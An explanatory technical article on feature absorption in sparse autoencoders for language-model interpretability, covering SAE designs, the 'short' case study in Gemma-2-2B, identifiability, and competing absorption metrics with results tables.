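# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and whether it reflects a feature basis that the data do not determine

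## Sparse autoencoders and what their latents are taken to mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to look for the concepts a model represents, and they interpret each hidden unit of the SAE, called a *latent*, as a detector for one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, however, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that seems to detect "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", where a more specific latent activates instead. They named this failure feature absorption. The cause may be the training penalty on activity, which the SAE can reduce by leaving a latent off. Alternatively, the data may not determine a unique set of features, so that "starts with S" and "short" are only one of several equally good ways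 to divide up the same activations.

### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are its activations. An SAE can work on activations from various points in the model. A common choice is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write one layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) as

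$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the attention step mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP step transforms it at each token separately. The normalisation steps are omitted. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the activation at layer $\ell$ is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. It therefore makes sense to ask which pieces sum to it.

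The linear representation hypothesis is a guess about those pieces. Each concept has a fixed direction $\phi_i$ in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ on input $x$. We can estimate it by projecting the activation onto $\phi_i$, and adding more of $\phi_i$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong form of the hypothesis, this holds for every concept, and in the weak form, only for some. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak form, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations and single directions can steer behaviour. They also list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

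A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model encodes $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, with a little interference between features. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts, which is why researchers stopped interpreting neurons one at a time. Superposition also remains unproven in large models. It predicts neurons that respond to several concepts, but as Barez and colleagues point out, such neurons can arise even where the features do not outnumber the neurons.

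If both hypotheses hold and only a few features are present on any one token, then each activation is a sparse sum of overlapping directions. Finding those directions is called dictionary learning, a problem that researchers in neuroscience and signal processing have studied for decades. Training an SAE is a scalable way to attempt it that takes little compute.

### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

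Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic design as follows, for an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when one latent fires and how strongly, and the corresponding column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of columns is called the *dictionary*, each column is an *atom*, and the vector $z$ of latent activations is the *code* for the input. Normally $n$ is far larger than $d$. Chanin and colleagues mostly examined SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small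 open model. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

The encoder and the decoder are separate matrices, so what makes a latent fire can differ from what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Absorption depends on the two being able to differ.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets how much sparsity counts. L1 is a stand-in for L0, the number of active latents, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. But L1 can fall without L0 falling. If an SAE halved every activation and doubled the length of every decoder column, the penalty would halve while the reconstruction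 and the number of active latents stayed the same. Designers prevent this by holding the decoder columns at unit length. Shrinkage is harder to prevent, because L1 pushes every positive activation towards zero, even when the latent's feature is clearly present.

Newer designs avoid L1 altogether. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The L1 term disappears from the loss, and $k$ fixes L0 directly. (Implementations usually add a small auxiliary term to revive *dead* latents, meaning latents that have stopped firing on anything.)

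A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, however much information it carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the largest activations across a whole batch, with an average of $k$ per token. In one of their SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. This selection makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training they switch to a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest positive activation in each of several batches.

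A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. With $a_i$ for the encoder's output before the threshold,

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This design keeps a penalty but applies it to L0 itself. Because the derivative is missing at the jump, training uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial but usable gradient there. Bussmann and colleagues object that L0 can't be set in advance, so one has to train with several penalty strengths and check the L0 that each produces. Chanin and colleagues did most of their measurements on the Gemma Scope SAEs, which are of this type.

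All of these designs still push the SAE to activate few latents. Under TopK, if the SAE uses one fewer latent to represent one concept, it can activate one more for another concept.

A good score on reconstruction and sparsity does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could have a separate latent for every point in activation space. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, but we would learn nothing from it.

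### Features and latents

A *feature* is a concept that the language model is assumed to represent. A *latent* is a unit of the SAE, which may or may not track a feature. Chanin and colleagues distinguish the two because earlier work used "feature" for both, and so assumed that latents track features, which is what needs to be checked.

People usually work out what a latent means by looking at the tokens on which it fires most strongly. Sites such as Neuronpedia collect these examples on a page for each latent. The method is quick and often convincing, but it shows only cases where the latent fired, so it cannot reveal tokens on which the latent should have fired but did not.

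Some vocabulary for relations between features and latents:

- A feature is the *child* of a *parent* feature if it is present only when the parent is, as "short" is present only when "starts with S" is.
- *Feature splitting* is the replacement of one latent in a small SAE by several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when a "starts with L" latent gives way to one for capital "L" and one for lowercase "l".
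- *Feature absorption* occurs when the parent's latent fails to fire on inputs where a child's latent fires and supplies the parent's direction.

Splitting can be harmless, because the capital and lowercase latents together still cover the letter. Absorption makes the parent latent fail to fire on some tokens it should cover, in a pattern that a person reading the latent would not guess. In *SAEBench*, a set of benchmark tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the right tokens and inexplicably misses the other 5%.

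### Checking a latent against a concept

To find such holes one treats the latent as a classifier and counts its mistakes. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the correct cases on which it fires. Say 1,000 tokens in a test set start with "S", and a latent fires on 800 of them and on 50 other tokens. Its precision is 800/850, or 0.94, and its recall is 0.80. The F1 score combines the two,

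$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and comes to 0.86 here. F1 is high only if both parts are. Absorption damages recall and can leave precision untouched, so a check of precision alone will miss it.

Counting mistakes shows that the latent missed some tokens, but not whether the language model represented the concept on those tokens. To test that, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations and not the SAE. From labelled examples, here tokens with their first letters, the probe learns one direction in activation space, the *probe direction*. It classifies a token as positive when the token's activation projects far enough along this direction. If the probe detects "starts with S" on the token "short" but the latent does not activate, the information was in the activation and the SAE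 put it somewhere else. Researchers can also use the cosine similarity between a decoder column and the probe direction to measure how closely the two align. However, a probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses.

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe trained on the activations of only the $k$ most useful SAE latents. Chanin and colleagues pick these latents by training a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty and keeping the $k$ with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare each latent's average activation on positive and negative examples. With $k = 1$, the probe tests whether a single latent captures the concept. If F1 rises sharply from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, the concept has probably split across latents.

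*Ablation* tests whether the model uses the information a latent carries, which probes cannot show. The experimenter runs the model with the SAE inserted, sets one latent to zero, and measures how the output changes. Because an SAE never reconstructs perfectly and its errors would also change the output, Chanin and colleagues add the missing part $x - \hat{x}$ back in. They ask the model for a word's first letter and record its score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. If zeroing a latent lowers this difference, the model was using information from that latent to answer.

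Zeroing latents is a demanding test of whether one has found all of a concept. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the concept's influence vanishes completely only if every latent that carries it is zeroed. On the word "short", zeroing the "starts with S" latent has no effect because that latent is already at zero.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

All these tools rest on the assumption that there is a correct dictionary, which the SAE can fail to learn. Whether there is one depends on *identifiability*. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine both it and its codes, apart from trivial changes such as the order, scale or sign of the latents.

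A small example, adapted from a proof by Chanin and colleagues, shows how this can fail. Let $f_1$ be a unit vector for "starts with S" and $f_2$ a perpendicular unit vector for whatever else distinguishes "short". Since "short" always starts with "S", the data contain only the activations $0$, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. We compare two dictionaries with two atoms each.

| Activation | Code with atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Code with atoms $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ |
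|---|---|---|
| $0$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. The same is true of a family of dictionaries between them, in which the second atom is $f_2 + \delta f_1$ and the code for "short" is $(1-\delta,\, 1)$, for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Reconstruction error is zero for all of them, so it can't distinguish them. If $f_2$ ever occurred on its own, the merged dictionary would need the code $(-1, 1)$ to reconstruct it. ReLU doesn't allow negative activations, so reconstruction error would then favour separate atoms. But a child never occurs without its parent, so only the sparsity term distinguishes the dictionaries. It favours the merged one, which uses one latent for "short" where the other uses two.

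So whether the dictionary is identifiable depends on whether the criterion is reconstruction alone or the whole training objective, and much of the disagreement about absorption comes from people assuming different criteria. Even with a fixed dictionary, the codes can be ambiguous. For example, if a dictionary contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, then "short" has two exact codes, one with two active latents and one with a single active latent.

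The literature also uses the word in two strengths. For Barez and colleagues, an SAE is identifiable if training recovers the true features that generated the activations, supposing there are such things. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that nobody can check this on a real model, because nobody has the true features to compare with. They ask for something testable: two SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data, should end up with nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. In symbols, with encoders $f, f'$ and dictionaries $D, D'$, there must be a matrix $\Pi$ that only reorders latents and flips signs, such that

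$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|D - D'\,\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for small tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ and almost every input $x$.

Nelson and colleagues call this agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the truth, which seems right, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true features. But even runs that agree perfectly can all miss the true features. If the penalty leads every run to merge "starts with S" into "short" in the same way, the runs will agree, and all of them will have absorbed the feature.

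## Recognising absorption in a trained autoencoder

In absorption, a latent with a clear meaning fails to activate on an input that fits that meaning. Other kinds of miss look the same at first, so identifying absorption requires checking whether another latent represents the concept instead. Chanin and colleagues did this for the word "short", and their checks can be applied to other latents.

### The word "short", step by step

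The SAE is from Gemma Scope and works on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Each prompt contains a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word whose first letter the model must supply. The probe and the SAE both take their input at the new word's token.

To find the main latent for "starts with S", Chanin and colleagues chose the one whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity to the "starts with S" probe, which was latent 6510. Choosing latents with a k-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results, because for most letters one or two latents stand far above the rest. As a classifier for "starts with S", latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S-words, it fires on every one except "short". The probe does detect the S on "short", and the model can spell the word, so missing information in the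 model can't explain why the latent doesn't fire.

Latent 1085 fires there instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". So far nothing is wrong, because a healthy SAE could also have a "short" latent, firing alongside the general one. The suspicious part would be a "short" latent that also supplies the "starts with S" direction. If the decoder columns have unit length, latent $i$ adds this much along the probe direction $p$:

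$$c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p) = z_i \cos(d_i, p),$$

where $z_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder column. The cosine for latent 1085 is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, and on a plot of all the cosines one could easily take it for noise. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires where it is active. The two factors cancel, and latent 1085 supplies about as much of the direction as the main latent normally would. This rules out the possibility that the SAE simply lost the first letter when it reconstructed "short".

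To test whether the model uses what latent 1085 supplies, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents on "short" one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The drop was above 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. These scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, so a drop of 6 cuts the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400.

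There is still an innocent reading. Latent 1085 identifies the word, and later layers might recognise "short" and look up its spelling. In that case zeroing the latent would ruin the answer even if it contained no "starts with S" direction at all. The second ablation tests this. Chanin and colleagues removed the probe component from the latent's direction,

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p,$$

and then ablated what was left. The effect vanished. Whatever else latent 1085 encodes about "short" is nearly irrelevant to the spelling answer, and the small component along the probe accounts for the drop.

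The evidence for absorption is convincing for this word in this SAE. The learned dictionary resembles the merged one in the earlier two-atom example, because its atom for "short" also includes "starts with S". This resemblance does not establish whether the merger misdescribes the model, since both dictionaries in that example reconstruct the data equally well.

Latent 6510 can stay inactive when the direction it detects is present because the encoder and decoder are separate. Its encoder row can contain a negative component along "short" while its decoder column still represents only "starts with S". In the two-atom example, an encoder row $f_1 - f_2$ gives 1 on the activation $f_1$ and 0 on $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help to detect absorption, but add that it could have other causes.

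In the discussion of an online summary of the paper, Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help" and absorbs both "starts with A" and "starts with H". They also saw partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly and both it and the absorbing latent affect the spelling answer. A search for main latents that don't fire at all would miss those cases.

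The ablations also need a layer where the information about the first letter is still at the word's own token. By around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has moved that information to the position where the model will answer. From then on, zeroing a latent at the word's token has little effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed anything.

### Other reasons for a silent latent

Most misses need not be absorption, and several other causes produce the same first symptom.

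- The concept may have split harmlessly. In a layer 0 SAE with an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with uppercase "L". Each is silent on half the job, but one can state the rule for the silence, and both latents align clearly with the probe. A k-sparse probe shows the split too: F1 for "L" rises by about 0.08 from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For "N", which has not split, every step adds less than 0.01. An absorbing latent usually covers one word or a few, so adding it to the probe barely moves F1.

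- The latent's firing threshold may be too high. The misses should then fall mainly on tokens where the concept is weak, meaning that their activations project only a little way along the probe direction. No other latent makes up the difference, and the missing part ends up in the reconstruction error. Low recall alone can't separate this from absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and both a strict threshold and absorption would produce that pattern.

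- The probe may detect something that the model does not use. Removing the probe direction from the whole activation would then leave the model's answer unchanged, at a layer early enough for the test to work. The probe can also be wrong about a token. Karvonen and colleagues guard against this by judging the main latents only on tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

- The label may be wrong. Someone who reads only the strongest activations might write "starts with S" for a latent that detects S-words at the start of a sentence. Here the missed tokens share a property, and a better label removes the misses without any need to look for a second latent.

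Someone could stretch the last of these to cover absorption itself. A commenter on the online summary asked why absorption counts as a defect if the latent really detects "starts with E and is not elephant" and is just mislabelled. Chanin and colleagues answered that absorption makes SAEs harder to use and computations harder to trace through them. A more direct answer is that the longer label describes when the latent fires but not its decoder direction, which is still plain "starts with E". The label also doesn't explain why the same direction appears in the "elephant" latent, and nobody could list all the exceptions without first running the tests that find them.

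### What absorption costs a user

The most obvious problem with absorption is missed detections. For first letters, one can compare the latent with a dictionary and count the misses. There is no reliable set of labels for a concept such as deception, so a monitor built on one latent could miss cases without anyone knowing. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a write-up of an attempt to find absorption without labelled data, gives the hypothetical example of a "deceptive behavior" latent that does not fire for deception on Mondays, an exception that a user would have no reason to check for.

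Absorption also makes circuits larger. A *circuit* is a set of connected units that perform some function inside the model, and researchers try to describe one with as few latents as possible. A spelling circuit should need only one "starts with E" latent. Chanin and colleagues point out that if the SAE has absorbed the feature, the circuit also needs the latent for "Europe" and every other latent that represents the first letter for a particular word. The circuit then appears to contain many word-specific mechanisms where the model may have a single general one.

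Edits also become unreliable. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B gives for a word. They set the latent best aligned with the probe for the true letter to zero, and set the corresponding latent for a randomly chosen new letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. On layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs produced a substantial shift towards the new letter. Editing worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150.

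But those averages combine some tokens that changed completely with others that did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern. On "short", the edit would zero a latent that is already at zero, and latent 1085 would still supply the S. However, Chanin and colleagues did not match the unaffected tokens to absorbing latents, and success also varied with the pair of letters, so absorption is a plausible but unproven cause of the unevenness. Whatever the cause, an average effect on a test set is a poor guide to whether an edit will steer the model on the next input.

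### Cases outside spelling

First letters make a convenient test because anyone can generate the labels, but they are an unusual feature to study, and absorption might occur only with them. When a reader raised this, Chanin and colleagues replied that they expected absorption wherever a common feature occurs together with rarer ones, though they had not yet tested this. For instance, a "noun" latent might fail to fire on "dogs" and "cats".

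Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example since then in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model that had learned from simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires consistently on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a corresponding latent, but it does not fire on "Lily", where a latent specific to "Lily" fires instead. The same happens with "Sue", which also has its own latent.

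The smaller SAE partly serves the purpose that a probe serves for spelling. Its latent covered "Lily", which suggests that the larger SAE's latent should have covered it too. However, the example shows only activations. The study did not zero the "Lily" latent to see whether the model stopped treating Lily as female, or repeat that test after removing the female direction from the latent. The example includes a latent that fails to fire and another that probably absorbed its feature, but it lacks the two ablations from the "short" case.

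Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a wider range of concepts, with ten families that included weekdays, countries, colours and animals. They trained SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. For each family, they trained a probe to detect any member and identified the family's main latents. They counted full absorption when every main latent was off and a single other latent supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection on the probe. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, TopK SAEs showed full absorption on about 25% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, and BatchTopK SAEs on about 30%. The TopK figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over three training runs.

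These numbers make it unlikely that absorption affects only spelling. They are weaker evidence than the "short" case, because a projection on a probe shows that a latent carries a direction, but not whether the model uses it. Harmless splitting could also inflate the numbers. The procedure adds a latent to the main set only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so if a family has split into one latent per member, a rare member's latent may be left out of the set and counted as absorbing.

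All of this work started from a concept the researchers had chosen in advance, but *Looking for feature absorption automatically* describes a search that doesn't need one. If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, then zeroing it should have some of the same effects later in the model as zeroing the "starts with S" latent, but the two latents should never fire on the same token. The project looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs, measuring the effects on the latents of an SAE at a later layer.

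The method did not work reliably. Some pairs had no apparent relation. Others fired together on a suitably written prompt, even though the co-occurrence data came from about a million prompts. Pairs of single-word latents also gave false positives. For example, a "Barack" latent and an "Obama" latent would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, with no absorption involved. Plausible cases of absorption appeared at both ends of the similarity scale, so no cut-off could separate them from the other pairs. The method would also fail if the later SAE had absorbed the same features in the same way.

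## Measuring how often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues inspected a single word, "short", using plots and ablations. Estimating how common absorption is requires a rule that a program can apply to thousands of tokens. Researchers now use three: the original absorption rate, and a mean score and a full score that replace its ablations with less compute-intensive calculations. All three begin by finding the latents that should fire, but they differ in what counts as evidence that another latent has taken over, and they can disagree completely on the same SAE.

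### The original absorption rate

The procedure handles one letter at a time. It uses tokens from the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, with an optional leading space.

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on 80% of the tokens, and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. Find the main latents with k-sparse probes. The best single latent is always a main latent. Then raise $k$ one step at a time, and add the new latent whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03.
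3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly and on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, draw 200 at random.
4. On each collected token, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter. Running the model once per latent would be slow, so this step uses integrated gradients, an approximation that adds up gradients between a baseline and the actual activations.
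5. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine with the probe above 0.025, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The rate for the letter is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly detects}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe correctly detects 150 S-words, the main latents miss 30 of them, and 12 of those 30 pass the last step. The absorption rate is then 12/150, or 8%. The other 18 misses are unexplained. Some may come from a firing threshold that is too high, and some may be absorption that the last step excludes.

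Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples, and put each one roughly in the middle of a range that they found gave similar results. For the F1 jump, the range is 0.01 to 0.05. The cosine cut-off mainly saves compute by avoiding ablations on irrelevant latents. Most absorbing latents they found had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so any cut-off between 0 and 0.05 should work. For the lead over the runner-up, they think anything from 0.5 to 3.0 would work. They also tried comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average one. On layers 0 to 3, the curves had nearly the same shape, and the version they adopted gave slightly lower rates.

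The rule requires the main latents to be completely off and one other latent to dominate. Chanin and colleagues made it this strict to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs in real SAEs, and they expect it to underestimate the true amount.

### What the first measurements found

They applied the rule to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and also trained TopK SAEs on Llama. Every SAE they tested absorbed features, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Absorption is therefore not specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design, although they tested only a few SAEs outside Gemma Scope.

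In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern by layer and varied a lot between letters. Splitting was also more common in SAEs with a lower L0, so a letter tended to have more main latents.

As L0 increases, the main latents also go from high precision and low recall to low precision and high recall. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, but no SAE matched the probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these L0 values as optimal. In a breakdown by letter, rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50.

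This trade-off makes the trend in the absorption rate harder to interpret, because the rate counts only misses. A latent that fired on every token would have an absorption rate of zero but would be useless as a detector. Part of the drop in the rate at high L0 may therefore come from main latents firing less selectively, so it makes sense to check precision as well before calling a high-L0 SAE better.

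### Replacing ablation with shares of the probe direction

Step 4 is the bottleneck because it is slow, needs a prompt that reliably makes the model spell, and stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggested instead measuring how much of the probe direction each latent supplies, and Karvonen and colleagues built this into SAEBench. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents, their test takes 26 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of set-up that can be reused for later SAEs.

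Let $p$ be the probe direction with unit length and $c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ the amount of it that latent $i$ supplies, as in the "short" case. Let $M$ be the set of main latents, chosen as before, and $A$ the set of absorbing latents, meaning other latents with a positive $c_i$ that pass certain filters. A token $x$ that the probe classifies correctly gets a nonzero score only if

$$\sum_{i \in M} c_i < x \cdot p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in A} c_i \ge \tau\,(x \cdot p).$$

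The first condition requires that the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains. The second requires that the absorbing latents supply at least a share $\tau$ of it. The score is then the absorbing latents' part of what the two groups supply together:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \sum_{i \in M} c_i}.$$

The mean score averages $s(x)$ over all the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting tokens that fail a condition as zero. Karvonen and colleagues adopted a graded score because manual inspection had revealed many cases that the original rule misses. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a main latent that still fired weakly, several latents that absorbed the feature together, or both.

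The filter settings affect the score, so two papers can report a "mean absorption" that they computed differently. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share $\tau$ of 0, a minimum cosine of −1, and a maximum number of absorbing latents equal to the dictionary size. These values turn the filters off, so every other active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. Dalili and Mahdavi say that they follow the benchmark's rule, but they use a minimum share of 40%, a minimum cosine of 0.1, and at most three absorbing latents.

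The full score is closer to the original rate, since it requires silent main latents but doesn't use ablation. Dalili and Mahdavi count a token if every main latent's activation is below $10^{-8}$ (off, allowing for rounding), and the other latent with the largest contribution, $j$, satisfies

$$\frac{c_j}{x \cdot p} \ge 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(d_j, p) \ge 0.025.$$

The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly detects, averaged over the letters for which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6.

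The same thresholds apply to their ten concept families, which have 4 to 16 members each. The tokens for these families come from ordinary text instead of a list of vocabulary items in a spelling prompt. The calculation does not depend on spelling, so it works for any concept with enough labelled examples. Ablation would have required, for each family, a prompt that makes the model state the concept.

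### One token under each rule

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules give different results. On the word "silver", the activation extends 10 units along the "starts with S" probe. The main latent fires weakly and contributes 2 of those units. A "silver" latent, whose cosine with the probe is 0.12, contributes 4.8, and a "metals" latent, whose cosine is 0.06, contributes 1.2. The reconstruction is missing the other 2 units.

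Under the original rule, this token doesn't count because the main latent is on, so the procedure never reaches the ablation step. The full score is zero for the same reason. With the filters off, the graded score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$. Dalili and Mahdavi's filters remove the "metals" latent because its cosine is low. The "silver" latent still supplies 48% of the projection, and the score is $4.8/(4.8+2) = 0.71$.

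In one modified case, the main latent is off, the other two latents supply the same amounts as before, and zeroing them lowers the model's score by 3.1 and 2.6. In the second, the SAE works as intended. The main latent supplies 9 units, and a few unrelated latents supply 0.5 in total because their directions happen to overlap with the probe.

| Invented case | Original rule | Graded score, filters off | Graded score, filters on | Full score |
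|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent weak | 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Main latent off, two absorbing latents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The original rule rejects the middle case because the "silver" latent leads by only 0.5. Absorption seems to occur there, so the rule undercounts. Turning the filters off can cause the opposite error, as the healthy case shows. A small positive score doesn't necessarily mean absorption, and an average over many tokens will include some of these background scores.

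### Rates under the newer scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0s from 20 to 640. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption again fell as L0 rose, and it got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for one that trains nested dictionaries. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, at three depths each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and absorption also worsened with width in these. (Their plots show one minus the absorption score, so higher is better.) These results agree with the first measurements, and some of the SAEs came from layers where the original rule can't be used.

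Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different trends on Pythia-160M than on larger models in all the measures that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption. They attribute this to the model, which probably represents things like spelling less robustly. The table shows Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results for two ordinary autoencoder designs on GPT-2 Small, a model of similar size. It lists the mean score first and the full score second, both averaged over training runs.

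| Design and number of latents | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 12,288 | 11.0% / 17.0% | 13.8% / 14.5% | 15.4% / 11.1% |
| TopK, 24,576 | 11.6% / 22.0% | 21.7% / 22.8% | 23.1% / 17.8% |
| TopK, 49,152 | 12.0% / 25.5% | 13.2% / 17.9% | 19.3% / 16.0% |
| BatchTopK, 12,288 | 18.5% / 20.7% | 31.7% / 28.8% | 35.9% / 32.6% |
| BatchTopK, 24,576 | 9.1% / 14.8% | 25.3% / 21.4% | 32.4% / 28.1% |
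| BatchTopK, 49,152 | 10.6% / 19.0% | 14.5% / 16.7% | 43.5% / 33.6% |

In every row, the mean score rises with L0, which is the opposite of the trend on Gemma-2-2B. The full score mostly falls as L0 rises for TopK, and is highest at an L0 of 240 for BatchTopK. Width has no consistent effect. At an L0 of 120, for example, the BatchTopK mean score falls steadily as the dictionary grows, while the TopK score rises and then falls.

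The two TopK scores move apart possibly because a larger budget of active latents lets the main latent stay weakly active while others supply most of the direction. Partial absorption would then replace full absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi did not test this explanation. The finding that wider and sparser SAEs absorb more is well supported for Gemma models but shouldn't be taken as a general law.

The full score often exceeds the mean score, even though a fully absorbed token should score 1 on both. This can happen because the minimum cosine for an absorbing latent is 0.025 in the full score but 0.1 in the mean score. A latent with a cosine of 0.05 that fires very strongly can therefore count as full absorption and add nothing to the mean score.

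On the concept families, the order reverses. With 24,576 latents, the two designs have mean scores of 49% to 66% and full scores of 21% to 30%. Other latents supply a large part of the "weekday" or "country" direction even where a main latent is on. A published SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger model, has an even wider gap on first letters, with a mean score of 66% and a full score of 17%.

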